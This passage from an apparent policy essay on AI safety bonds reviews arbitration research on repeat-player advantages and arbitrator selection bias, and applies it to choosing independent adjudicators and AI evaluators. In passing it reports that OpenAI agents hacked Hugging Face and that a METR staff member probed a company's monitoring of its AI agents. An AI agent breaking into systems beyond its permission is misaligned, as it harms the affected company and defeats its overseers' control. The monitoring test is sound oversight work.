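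The risk became clearer in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It isn't publicly known exactly what they shared. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the legal policy specialist Charlie Bullock explains that Californian law generally protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside organisations as they used to. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during an investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

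A bond could fill part of this gap by having the developer promise not to punish employees who confidentially give relevant evidence to the adjudicator. Employees should be able to enforce that promise themselves. It should not cover evidence given to the beneficiary, which might be a competitor.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in the US Congress, would protect people who report AI security flaws or violations to federal authorities or inside their companies. Employers could not use an arbitration agreement to waive those rights, so an employee fired for making such a report could take the employer to court. This limit applies to the employee's claim, and a developer and a beneficiary could still arbitrate the forfeiture of the bond.

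## Do companies that arbitrate often win more often?

In most of the samples researchers have examined since the 1990s, companies that appear often in American employment and consumer arbitration do better than companies that appear once, but researchers disagree about the cause. The cause matters for a safety bond because a developer that posts a bond for every new model might face several claims, while a victims' fund might bring only one. If developers won because they kept their promises, the bond would be working, but if they won because adjudicators wanted the developers to hire them again, it would deter very little.

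### Galanter's argument about the courts

The theory that frequent participants have an advantage began with courts, where the parties don't choose the judge. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, an essay he describes as speculative, distinguishes repeat players from "one-shotters". A repeat player, such as an insurance company, has been in many similar cases and expects to be in more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car accident, usually has a claim that is either very large for them or too small to be worth the cost of suing. Being in court often doesn't help much by itself. For example, a penniless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting gains almost nothing from the experience.

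A repeat player writes the contract and keeps the records. It has specialists, gets to know the court's staff, and has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats to fight more credible. It can risk losing one case outright if the same approach brings better results over a hundred. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one, so that the law gradually moves in its favour. A one-shot party's one advantage is that it can fight as hard as it likes without worrying about the next case.

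These advantages don't depend on a biased judge, and a large AI developer would have most of them in a bond dispute, since its lawyers would probably draft the terms and a $50 million deposit is small compared with the company's value. Confidential awards would make it harder to build up favourable precedents, but they would also give the developer an advantage that Galanter's litigants lacked. It would know the rulings in all its earlier cases, which a new claimant couldn't read.

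Arbitration raises a further concern because the parties help choose the arbitrator and pay the fees. An arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to please whichever side is likely to arbitrate again.

### What the win rates show

In *Employment Arbitration*, Amsler (1997, published under the name Bingham) examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once. Employees won some money in 71% of cases against one-shot employers but in only 16% against repeat employers. Those who won recovered 48% of their claim against one-shot employers and 11% against repeat employers. Together, these figures imply that the average employee recovered about a third of the claim against one-shot employers and less than 2% against repeat employers.

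The sample was small and mixed different kinds of employee. Executives often sued under contracts they had negotiated themselves, while ordinary workers relied on a personnel manual their employer had written. Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) report in *Arbitration Nation* that Amsler later found employees won 69% of claims under negotiated contracts and 21% under manuals. Repeat employers faced more of the claims based on manuals, so the type of contract may explain much of their advantage.

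Better data became available after California required arbitration providers to publish basic facts about employment and consumer cases, including the company, the arbitrator and the sum awarded. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) publishes these facts for its cases across the country. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) uses the AAA data to study 1,213 awards, all made under procedures that employers had written, so it excludes executives with negotiated contracts. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, covers more recent AAA cases. Chandrasekher and Horton collected 40,775 cases from four providers, of which about 6,800 were AAA and JAMS employment and consumer cases that ended in an award.

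The Searle Civil Justice Institute at Northwestern University studied consumer cases in the AAA's files from 2007 and rejected the idea that arbitration unduly favours frequent defendants. The table gives the percentage of awards that employees or consumers won in each study. The Searle figures come from Chandrasekher and Horton's summary.

| Study | Cases | Awards | Against one-shot companies | Against repeat companies |
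|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | Employment, 1993–94 | 270 | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin | AAA employment, 2003–07 | 1,213 | 32% | 17% |
| Wintman | AAA employment, 2012–18 | 1,303 | 29.5% | 20% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton | AAA employment, 2010–16 | 1,659 | 24% | 21% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton | JAMS employment, 2010–16 | 310 | 29% | 32% |
| Chandrasekher and Horton | AAA consumer, 2010–16 | 4,570 | 48% | 25% |
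| Chandrasekher and Horton | JAMS consumer, 2010–16 | 289 | 36% | 19% |
| Searle Institute | AAA consumer, 2007 | 240 | 55% | 52% |

Five of the eight comparisons show a clear gap. The differences in the other three, from the Searle study and Chandrasekher and Horton's two sets of employment cases, are small enough to be due to chance.

These comparisons are crude because they put a local firm with two cases in the same group as a national chain with hundreds. Chandrasekher and Horton therefore also sorted companies into tiers by how often they appeared, and controlled for the type of case, the claimant's lawyers and other factors. In AAA employment cases, they then found an effect that had not appeared in the simple comparison. An employee's chance of winning was 9.6 percentage points lower against companies in the second-highest tier than against one-shot companies, and 14.9 points lower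 against those in the highest. In AAA consumer cases, a consumer's chance was 23.4 points lower against the most frequent companies. At JAMS, however, they found no clear effect in employment or consumer cases after applying the controls. They did find a large effect in JAMS injury cases, but only nine of those awards involved a one-shot defendant.

Other studies report changes in the odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A percentage change in the odds differs from the percentage change in the chance of winning. In Colvin's model, an employee's odds are 49% lower against a repeat employer. Starting from the 32% win rate against one-shot employers, this would reduce the chance of winning to about 19%, not 16%.

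Colvin and Gough (2015), in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, extended the AAA data to 2,802 awards over 11 years and counted every appearance by each employer. According to Chandrasekher and Horton, each additional case lowered the employee's odds by 0.3%. At that rate, 100 additional cases would lower the odds by 26% (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), reducing a 25% chance of winning to about 20%.

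The largest estimates come from two earlier articles by Horton and Chandrasekher, which also used tiers. In *After the Revolution* (2015), a study of 4,839 AAA consumer cases, consumers' odds of winning were 79% lower against companies in the second-highest tier and 94% lower against those in the highest. A consumer with a 50% chance of beating a one-shot company would have about a 17% chance against a company in the second-highest tier and a 6% chance against one in the highest. In *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (2016), a study of 5,883 employment cases, employees' odds of winning were about 58% lower against companies in either tier.

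The evidence that companies with many arbitrations win more often is fairly strong in AAA cases, though the size of the effect varies a great deal with the kind of dispute and the counting method. The evidence from JAMS is mixed. Nearly all these studies use AAA records, so they provide little evidence about institutions such as the ICC.

### When the same arbitrator returns

If arbitrators favour companies that might hire them again, employees should do especially badly when an employer appears repeatedly before the same arbitrator. The same would happen if employers learned which arbitrators tended to agree with them and kept choosing those.

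Colvin compared cases among repeat employers to test this separately from the general advantages of large companies. Employees won 12.0% of cases in which the employer and arbitrator met more than once in the data, and 18.6% of the others. Employees without a lawyer did worst, winning 8.0% of cases with a repeated pairing.

Some researchers object to counting the first meeting between an employer and an arbitrator, because the arbitrator can't know that the employer will return. Colvin replies that an arbitrator who wants more work might use the first case to make a good impression. When he left out first meetings, a gap remained but was no longer significant at the 5% level. With the larger sample, Colvin and Gough found that each repeated pairing lowered the employee's odds of winning by 6.2%, which would compound to about 47% after ten pairings.

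Two more recent studies found nothing similar. Chandrasekher and Horton counted only second and later meetings and found that employees in AAA employment cases were 8.2 percentage points *more* likely to win them. Wintman found no significant difference in a simple comparison and a marginally significant one in employees' favour after adding controls.

Colvin had earlier suggested a possible explanation. An employee's lawyer who specialises in arbitration may agree with the employer's lawyer to keep using an arbitrator they both trust. These pairings would be good for employees and could hide others that were bad for them. As more of these specialists took such cases, the average result across all pairings might well have changed.

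Wintman concludes that the largest firms' advantage is not unique to arbitration, because it doesn't seem to depend on the parties' power to influence who decides. This is a reasonable inference, but the thesis has no court data to test it. The pairing test can also miss a more general bias. An arbitrator who wants work from large employers as a group has a reason to favour all of them, including those they have never met. Every large employer's results would then improve, and repeated pairings would look no different from first meetings.

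### Debt collectors and medical bills

The National Arbitration Forum is the best-known example of a private institution accused of siding with its most frequent users. The Minnesota company handled large numbers of claims by banks and debt collectors against consumers. In July 2009, the state's attorney general sued it, alleging that it presented itself as neutral while hiding financial ties to the debt-collection industry. The Forum settled within days by agreeing to stop accepting new consumer cases, so no court decided whether the alleged ties had affected any rulings.

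Win rates would not have helped much in deciding that. Chandrasekher and Horton mention a study by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of Forum cases filed against lenders between 2000 and 2004, in which consumers won 53 of 97 awards, or 55%. The American Bankers' Association paid for the study. More importantly, it covered claims against lenders, whereas the main worry was lenders' claims against consumers. Creditors would win most collection cases even in a fair forum, since many debtors owe the money and some never respond.

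The allegation about ownership was more serious than any of these percentages. A safety bond should therefore require the institution to disclose its owners and any money the institution or its owners receive from AI developers outside the case. A forum set up for AI disputes would need this rule most, because developers are the most likely source of its funding.

In American disputes over medical bills, the frequent party is the claimant, which reverses the usual roles. The No Surprises Act, in force since January 2022, protects patients from certain unexpected bills when a doctor or hospital is outside their insurer's network. The provider and the insurer must then settle the payment between themselves. If they can't agree, an arbitrator chooses one of their proposed figures. Frequent claimants, often large provider groups, win most of these cases.

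Experience of arbitration can't fully explain the providers' high win rate, because large insurers also arbitrate often. But the providers decide which bills to dispute, and they will choose those on which the insurer's payment looks low. They may also be better at judging how much they can ask for before the insurer's figure looks more reasonable. Arbitrators also have an incentive to favor providers, because they earn a fee for each case and providers will file more cases if they expect to win. Each of these explanations predicts a high win rate for the providers.

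The same pattern could appear with a bond if a permanent non-profit brought the claims. It might investigate 20 suspected breaches and pursue only the three with the clearest records. Winning all three would be evidence of careful selection rather than a biased tribunal, though a developer that lost might claim bias.

### Why frequent parties might win

A higher win rate alone does not prove bias. At least five other explanations are plausible, and several are probably true at once.

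**Settling the strong claims.** An experienced company may recognise the claims it is likely to lose, settle them, and leave only weak ones for the arbitrator. The Searle researchers favoured this explanation. They also tried a second definition of a repeat player, a company that had told the AAA where to send claims against it. Consumers won 43% of cases against these companies and 56% against others. But these companies settled 71% of their disputes and the others 55%, which suggested that they were screening out the strong claims.

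Later work found little support for this in employment cases. Colvin and Gough found that repeat employers were neither more nor less likely to settle. In Chandrasekher and Horton's AAA data, the most frequent employers were 10.3 percentage points less likely than one-shot employers to end a case before an award. Wintman's figures imply that repeat employers settled about 64% of their cases and one-shot employers about 71%. Wintman takes this as serious evidence against the screening theory.

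It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theory is about which claims a company settles, and these tests measure how many. Suppose two employers each face 100 claims. Forty are strong and would succeed 80% of the time, and 60 are weak and would succeed 10% of the time. Both employers settle 60 claims. The first settles all 40 strong claims and 20 weak ones, so employees win only 10% of the cases that remain. The second settles at random, which leaves 16 strong claims and 24 weak ones, and employees win

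(16 × 0.8 + 24 × 0.1) / 40 = 38%.

The two employers settle equally often and the arbitrator treats everyone alike, yet the win rates are 10% and 38%. To detect this kind of screening, researchers would need independent reviewers to grade the claims before settlement without knowing the company's name. They would also need to know the sums paid in settlement, which companies usually keep secret.

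Large employers may win more often because they treat their staff more fairly, or because their grievance procedures resolve valid complaints before anyone files for arbitration. Internal complaint records would help to test this, as would comparing the same employer's results in court and in arbitration, since an employer with good personnel policies should do well in both. Good conduct would also be the best explanation for repeated wins in AI bond cases, where a developer might win ten in a row because it had finished its tests every time.

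**Weaker or bundled claims.** Arbitrators dismissed 18% of the cases in Wintman's sample without a full hearing. Wintman's figures imply a dismissal rate of about 21% against repeat employers and 7% against one-shot employers, and Wintman suggests that frequent employers may have found a new way to gain an advantage. But Chandrasekher and Horton describe a law firm that filed 1,354 AAA claims against the retailer Macy's on one day in September 2013. When hundreds of claims depend on the same legal question, one ruling can dismiss them all, and counting each claim separately will exaggerate the repeat employer's success. Researchers could avoid this by treating each batch as one dispute.

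Chandrasekher and Horton found that a law firm's experience in arbitration can help employees too. In AAA employment cases, employees won 10% of the time without a lawyer, 21% with a law firm that appeared only once, and 30% with a repeat firm. At JAMS, the figures were 10%, 23% and 43%. Good law firms also choose good cases, so these gaps overstate what the lawyers contributed. But in AAA consumer cases, consumers with repeat firms won only 28% of the time, about the same as those without a lawyer, while those whose firms appeared only once won 47%. Mass filings may be part of the reason.

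The California disclosures name the claimant's lawyer but apparently not the company's, so researchers can't easily tell whether the company's experience matters or only its lawyers'. They could learn more by checking whether a company does better in its tenth case than in its first, with the same lawyers and similar claims. If so, it has probably learned something, but if it did equally well in both, its size or conduct is a better explanation for its results.

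For *The devil is in the details* (2020), Talesh and Alter observed 57 hearings on consumers' complaints about defective cars. In California, manufacturers funded the system, and an outside organisation ran it and trained the single arbitrator who heard each case. Vermont used a state-run board of a technical expert, a car dealer and three citizens, who had little or no formal training. Talesh and Alter conclude that the design of a system and the training of its arbitrators affect how much advantage repeat players get, and that private training can introduce the values of business managers. An arbitrator could therefore favour a company without hoping to gain anything from it. The study covers only two systems, but observing hearings can reveal influence that data on awards can't show.

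That leaves the suspicion that arbitrators favour companies because they want more work. The best test would assign arbitrators to cases at random and tell some of them in advance that the company could never appoint them again. If those arbitrators ruled for the company less often, the prospect of future work would probably explain the difference. Few companies would agree to this. A more practical test would compare the same arbitrator's decisions on similar claims against companies that are likely to return and companies that are not. Studies of how parties select arbitrators come closer to this test than win rates do.

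### What this means for a bond

The problem is probably worse in employment arbitration than it would be in a bond dispute. The employer writes the procedure, and the employee has to accept it to get the job. In 97% of Colvin's cases, the employer paid all the arbitration fees apart from a small filing fee. This makes arbitration affordable for employees, but it also means that the arbitrator's income comes from one side. The median award to a winning employee was $36,500, too little to attract many experienced lawyers. The parties to a $50 million bond would negotiate its terms, and both could find good lawyers. But only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so an arbitrator who offended one of them could lose a large share of the available work.

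Bond disputes are unlikely ever to produce enough rulings to measure the effect. Suppose beneficiaries won 30% of cases against developers that appeared once and 20% against frequent ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

rulings in each group. At five rulings a year, that would take more than a century. Developers and beneficiaries will therefore have to decide how to guard against bias without knowing whether there is any.

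Some precautions are easy to take. The bond's terms could require that the adjudicator receive a fixed fee from the deposit, so that neither side pays the adjudicator directly, and could bar the adjudicator from other work for the developer for several years. The parties could also publish the names of the adjudicator and both sides' lawyers with each ruling, so that new claimants could see who had decided earlier cases and how.

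Making the beneficiary a repeat player would help even more. Colvin contrasts employment arbitration with labour arbitration in unionised workplaces, where the union and the employer both return regularly and an arbitrator who favoured either one would risk losing the other's work. If a single non-profit brought every claim under five developers' bonds, it would appear more often than any one developer. It would build its own records of past awards and know the arbitrators at least as well as the developers did. It would also have several of the advantages Galanter described.

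## Does the way adjudicators are chosen change what they decide?

The way arbitrators are chosen does change what they decide in disputes between American investors and their stockbrokers. Both sides choose from the same random list, but the brokerage firm usually knows much more about the people on it, and arbitrators who award investors less are more likely to be chosen. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) estimate that the firms' advantage costs the average investor about $60,000. Their study is better evidence about selection than any comparison of win rates, because the names on each list are drawn at random.

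### How brokerage firms use their strikes

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs these arbitrations. In a case with three arbitrators, a computer draws three lists of ten names from a roster of more than 7,000 people. Under the rules in force from 2007, each side could strike up to four names from each list without giving a reason, then ranked the rest. The candidate with the best combined ranking on each list was appointed. Arbitrators earned $300 per hearing session and nothing for being on the roster.

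Egan and colleagues collected 4,699 cases from 1998 to 2019, with a median claim of $240,000. They first estimated how the share of a claim that investors recovered varied with the allegations, the financial product, the broker's past misconduct, the place and the date. They then measured each arbitrator's leaning by whether the arbitrator consistently awarded more or less than expected for similar cases. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 on the median claim.

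Many arbitrators decided only a few cases, so chance can make an arbitrator seem to lean one way. Accounting for who the arbitrator was raised the share of variation in awards that the researchers could explain from 19% to 55%, but shuffling the arbitrators among the cases at random still raised it to 37%. The 14-point estimate allows for this noise, but it only compares arbitrators with each other and can't show what a correct award would have been.

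In the 536 cases for which the researchers had the full random lists of candidates, arbitrators whose awards were below average were roughly 50% more likely to be chosen than those whose awards were above average. If both sides had known the candidates equally well, each would have struck those who leaned the other way, and leaning towards the industry would not have helped an arbitrator get work.

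Two other findings suggest that the advantage comes from knowing more about the arbitrators. Investors who hired lawyers from a specialist association got arbitrators who usually awarded about 8 points more than the arbitrators of investors who represented themselves. When FINRA replaced unlimited strikes with four per list in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half. However, the evidence that firms keep private "strike lists" is anecdotal, and the study found only modest signs that experienced firms chose better than inexperienced ones.

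A safety bond that used a list of ten would carry the same risk. Suppose the candidates are numbered from 1, the most favourable to the developer, to 10, the most favourable to the beneficiary, and each side strikes four. If both sides know the candidates, the beneficiary strikes 1 to 4 and the developer strikes 7 to 10, which leaves 5 and 6, with an average position of 5.5. If only the developer knows them, the beneficiary strikes at random. The adjudicator is then equally likely to be any of the first six, and the average position falls to 3.5.

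### How competition shifts the whole pool

Arbitrators know that firms are watching, so some may change how they decide. In the study's model, each arbitrator has a view *b* of the fair award but can choose to give a different award, *a*. The arbitrator weighs the chance of selection against the discomfort of being unfair and maximises

(chance of selection, given *a*) × (fee − θ × |*a* − *b*|),

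where θ measures how much it bothers the arbitrator to depart from the fair award. When only the firms are well informed, lower awards improve the chance of selection. If arbitrators cared about nothing but money, each would try to be slightly friendlier to the industry than the others, until all of them were as friendly as possible. They would then all decide alike, and comparing them with each other would reveal no bias at all.

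Real arbitrators seem to care about fairness, but only up to a point. Egan and colleagues infer from the change in awards after 2007 that an arbitrator will lower an award by one percentage point for an extra $100 of income. On that basis, investors recover 53% of their claims on average and would recover 61% if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator. About 4.5 of the 8 points lost come from firms striking arbitrators, and 3.5 from the whole pool shifting towards firms. Hiring a specialist lawyer helps an investor only with the loss from strikes, because arbitrators have no reason to adapt to the rare investor who knows them.

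The model also predicts what other rules would do to the average award if investors remained uninformed.

| Change in the rules | Predicted effect on the average award |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, with no strikes | +8 points |
| Fifteen names on each list instead of ten | +3.7 points |
| Six strikes instead of four | −6 points |
| Fifteen names and six strikes (FINRA's 2017 change) | −0.7 points |
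| Double the fee | −6 points |
| Cut the fee by a quarter | +1 point |
| Arbitrators stop caring about future work | +1 to +3 points |

The last row contains a range because the paper gives two figures. These predictions depend on a simplified model in which investors know nothing about individual arbitrators, so the direction of the predicted effects is more reliable than their size.

If investors were as well informed as the firms, the case for random assignment would largely disappear. The average award under the existing rules would be about 60%, almost the same as under a random draw, but the variance of awards would be 68% lower because each side would strike the arbitrators most extreme in the other's favour. The better rule for a safety bond therefore depends on the beneficiary. A victims' fund that brings one claim would do better with a random draw, while a non-profit that brings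 every claim under several bonds could probably use its strikes as well as the developers use theirs.

### Knowing who appointed you

When each side nominates one of three arbitrators, a party can pick someone who already sympathises with it, and the nominee may then start to favour that party because it appointed them. Researchers can't separate these two effects by studying past awards, so *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) used an experiment to isolate the second.

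Puig's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Wolters Kluwer) reports an experiment in which 266 arbitration specialists read a short description of an imaginary case and were asked how the parties should share the costs. Some, chosen at random, were told that one of the parties had appointed them, while the others weren't told who had. Those told of a party appointment were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. Because the appointments were assigned at random, the parties' skill in choosing sympathetic people can't explain the difference.

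The size of the effect may not carry over to a bond dispute. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, and less over whether a test score exceeded a limit. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, also objects that arbitrators in real cases face many influences at once, some of which may cancel out. Rogers quotes the researcher Susan Franck on the difference between answering a survey for half an hour and spending two or three years on a case. The experiment also tested individuals, whereas in a real tribunal the two nominees may offset each other and leave the decision to the president.

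Like the experiment, records of dissenting opinions in disputes between foreign investors and governments suggest that arbitrators tend to side with the party that appointed them. Rogers discusses two studies, neither of which found an arbitrator dissenting against the party that appointed them, but notes that the studies counted some mild separate opinions as dissents and that tribunals were unanimous in roughly 80% of cases. Both points make the problem look smaller, but if appointment had no influence, at least a few dissents should have gone against the appointing party. We can't tell from the records whether the parties chose sympathetic people or the appointment made them sympathetic.

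Rogers would keep party nominees because they can act as devil's advocates and stop the other arbitrators from agreeing too quickly. In a dispute over Grok 4.1's score of 49%, a nominee who understood statistics might explain to two lawyers why the result was uncertain, but an expert witness could do that without a vote.

In *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, Kapeliuk (2010) examined published awards from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, by tribunals with at least one repeatedly appointed arbitrator. These arbitrators showed no bias and no tendency to split the difference, and those who presided were less reluctant to reach extreme outcomes than the parties' nominees. Kapeliuk suggests that repeat arbitrators may care more about a reputation for expertise and fairness than about pleasing either side.

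This result is compatible with the brokerage study. Claims at ICSID often run to hundreds of millions of dollars, so both sides can afford to research the candidates, and they can read many earlier awards. A developer and a well-funded non-profit would be in a similar position. But nominees who lean in opposite directions can still produce a balanced overall pattern, so Kapeliuk's finding is better evidence about the system than about any single arbitrator.

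### When a published record makes decisions worse

*Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2013) shows how publishing each arbitrator's wins and losses can make decisions less accurate, even if selection works best when both sides know the candidates.

In the model, an arbitrator can hear at most two cases. Some arbitrators are biased and always rule for the same side. The others know the right answer and prefer to give it, but they also want the fee for a second case. The parties see three candidates, and each party can veto one. They know only how likely each candidate is to be biased.

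Imagine an arbitrator who seems to have a 30% chance of being biased towards developers, and whose first case is one that the developer deserves to win. If observers expect an honest arbitrator to rule for developers half the time, a ruling for this developer raises their suspicion to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%.

A ruling against the developer removes any suspicion that the arbitrator favors developers, because an arbitrator who did would never make one. An honest arbitrator can therefore clear their name by ruling against the developer even when the developer should win.

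Whether they do so depends on the fee. Count the satisfaction of a correct decision as 1 and the fee as *b*. A second case is worth 1 + *b*, since the arbitrator has no further career to protect by then and will decide it correctly. Giving the wrong answer in the first case pays if

(increase in the chance of a second case) × (1 + *b*) > 1.

If the wrong answer raises that chance from 20% to 50%, an adjudicator gains by giving it whenever the fee is worth more than about 2.3 times the satisfaction of being right.

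When fees are low, nearly all honest arbitrators decide correctly, and published records help the parties veto biased ones. When fees are high and all the candidates look equally suspect, decisions are less accurate with published records than when the parties veto candidates without them. A balanced record is therefore weak evidence of fairness, since an arbitrator may have deliberately decided some cases wrongly to balance it. Kapeliuk found that the records of individual investment arbitrators were not always balanced, which suggests that at least some of them don't do this.

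The model leaves out the possibility that publicity may lead biased arbitrators to decide more fairly to protect their reputations. Klement and Neeman acknowledge this, and suggest that high fees and published records would help if most arbitrators were biased. They add that the problem would disappear if outsiders could judge whether each decision was right. This is another reason to publish reasoned awards in safety bond disputes, and not just a count of who won. A reader who knows why the tribunal thought testing was unfinished has less need to guess the arbitrator's sympathies from a list of results.

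The results also change if all the candidates are suspected of leaning the same way, as might happen when one side picks the institution that maintains the list. If most candidates are probably biased towards developers, the developer will use its veto on the rare one who seems honest. A random draw would then be more accurate than letting the parties choose.

### A forum shaped by its client

A company can also influence the rules of the forum, whoever the arbitrators are. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), ticket buyers accused Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of using monopoly power to inflate prices. Ticketmaster's terms sent such claims to New Era ADR, a young company. Live Nation's lawyers had helped shape its procedure for mass claims, which let an arbitrator decide a few test cases and apply the results to other buyers who had taken no part in them. A US federal appeals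 court held that the arbitration agreement was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, so the buyers could continue their case in court.

New Era's procedure was itself unfair, so the court did not have to find that any arbitrator was biased. A new arbitration centre for AI disputes could have the same weakness if developers were its first customers and commented on its draft rules before any beneficiary existed. The law might not help the beneficiary of a safety bond, since courts use unconscionability mainly to protect people who had no real chance to negotiate. The bond should therefore specify which version of the rules applies and require both sides' consent to any later change. Otherwise, the developer could sign the bond, help write a revision of the rules, and then benefit from it.

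### A small world of AI evaluators

FINRA can draw on thousands of arbitrators, many of whom have never worked in finance. Far fewer people can judge whether someone tested an advanced AI model properly, and many of them depend on developers in some way.

This dependence doesn't require fees. METR, for example, is funded by donations, but it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free use of them. Besides its two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR published an account in March 2026 of a staff member's three-week attempt to find weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. If a bond barred adjudicators who had worked with the developer, METR would be excluded from most of the cases where its knowledge would be useful.

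In its 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies withdraw without anyone being told, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

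These compromises are reasonable for a voluntary study that needed four competitors to take part, but they would be much harder to accept in an adjudicator. A beneficiary with $50 million at stake would want the tribunal to investigate an unflattering claim and decide whether it was true, even if that made the developer less cooperative next time. METR's candour about its relationships is a reason to trust it more than an evaluator that doesn't disclose similar ones, but disclosure doesn't remove the pressure to keep developers cooperative.

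METR is not a special case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They want many more auditors, and recommend rules to stop developers from shopping for a favourable one. The field is small enough that the paper's long list of contributors includes staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four groups that OpenAI has admitted as assessors.

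Some legislators would write this dependence into law. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private organisations to audit their risk management. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five approved organisations. Developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under such schemes, and the essay argues that this gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. Egan's model suggests that competition among verifiers could make this worse, since each would gain by being slightly more lenient than the others.

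The essay's alternative is compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses a developer's risks has money to lose. That might make ratings before an accident more honest, but a financial stake would be a poor basis for choosing a bond's adjudicator. An insurer that had guaranteed the bond would have to pay if the adjudicator found a breach, so it would prefer an adjudicator who rarely does.

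### Would anyone compete for bond work?

There are two good reasons to think the brokerage results exaggerate the danger for bonds. The first is that bond cases may be too rare to build a career on. If five developers each faced one contested claim every two years, and each case needed three adjudicators, there would be 7.5 appointments a year. In a pool of 30 people, each could expect one about every four years. Few people would damage their reputation for such an uncertain reward, although an appointment worth $100,000 or more might still tempt some.

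Second, a single non-profit that brought all the claims would also be a repeat player, so an adjudicator who always favoured developers would lose the non-profit's approval.

Neither reason is enough by itself, because the main rewards for pleasing a developer come from outside bond cases. An AI evaluator may want early access to the next model, a research contract or a job, and the non-profit can offer little to match these. The rarity of bond cases could even make this worse, since adjudicators would have to earn their living from other work, and developers are among their most likely employers. Retired judges and commercial arbitrators depend less on AI companies, but they would need technical help from people in the same small field as the evaluators.

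So a bond's drafters should worry less about adjudicators who want to be appointed in another bond case than about those who want something else from a developer, and should choose remedies accordingly.

### Remedies

Letting a neutral institution appoint all three adjudicators would remove the parties' nominees, and with them the effect that Puig and Strezhnev measured. Parties may resist this. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, cited by Rogers, 79% of respondents felt that party appointments increased their confidence in arbitration, and only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to appoint well. As a compromise, each side could nominate an adjudicator without the nominees being told who chose them. This should weaken a nominee's loyalty, but each side could still choose a sympathiser, and in a field this small nominees might easily guess who chose them.

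A random draw from a fixed list looks better for most bonds. The developer and the beneficiary would approve, say, 15 names when they sign, before either knows what the dispute will be about, so neither could choose an adjudicator to suit the case. A draw can still be unlucky, so a large bond should use three adjudicators. If five of the 15 would always favour the developer in a close case, a single adjudicator has a 33% chance of being one of them, but the chance that they form a majority of three is about 24%. A one-time beneficiary should get independent advice before approving the list, because otherwise the developer will use its better knowledge of the candidates when the list is agreed.

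Appointing adjudicators for a single long term would remove the hope of reappointment, but on its own this may achieve little. In Egan's model, ending arbitrators' concern for future work raises awards by only one to three points, because well-informed firms can still choose the arbitrators they like best. Permanent bodies can also have leanings. *Impartiality US Influence In International Trade Courts*, an analysis of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, finds that the body was 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to accept a claim when it was linked to the appealing country by shared nationality. The United States accounted for most of the effect.

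Members of the Appellate Body served four-year terms that could be renewed once, so the finding doesn't prove that single terms would fail. But long terms make each appointment more worth fighting over. Rogers cites research on how candidates for the Appellate Body learned to hide their views on controversial issues, and notes that governments later paralysed it by blocking appointments. A bond whose adjudicators serve fixed terms therefore needs an appointing authority that fills a vacancy if the parties can't agree within, say, 30 days.

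Cooling-off periods address the jobs and contracts a developer can offer. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. For an adjudicator, the period after the case seems more important, because a future employer has more to offer than a past one. A two- or three-year ban on working for the developer would be a real sacrifice for a machine-learning researcher, whose skills could become outdated in that time, so the bond would have to fund compensation. The ban before the case could be shorter, or cover only work on the model in dispute, to avoid excluding nearly everyone with relevant experience.

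Paying this money as a higher fee for each case would be a mistake, because both models suggest that higher fees can lead adjudicators to work harder to be chosen and to decide less accurately. A modest annual retainer for everyone on the list, whether or not they hear a case, would pay them for being available without adding to their incentive to compete for cases. At $20,000 each, 15 people would cost $300,000 a year, so several developers would probably have to share the list.

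Disclosure is much less burdensome. In *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), Halliburton, an oil-services company, had claimed on its Chubb insurance policy after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A court appointed the president of the tribunal, who later accepted an appointment from Chubb in another case about the same accident and did not tell Halliburton. The UK Supreme Court held that he had a legal duty to disclose the second appointment. But it refused to remove him, because on the facts a fair-minded observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias. Parliament added a duty of disclosure to the Arbitration Act in 2025.

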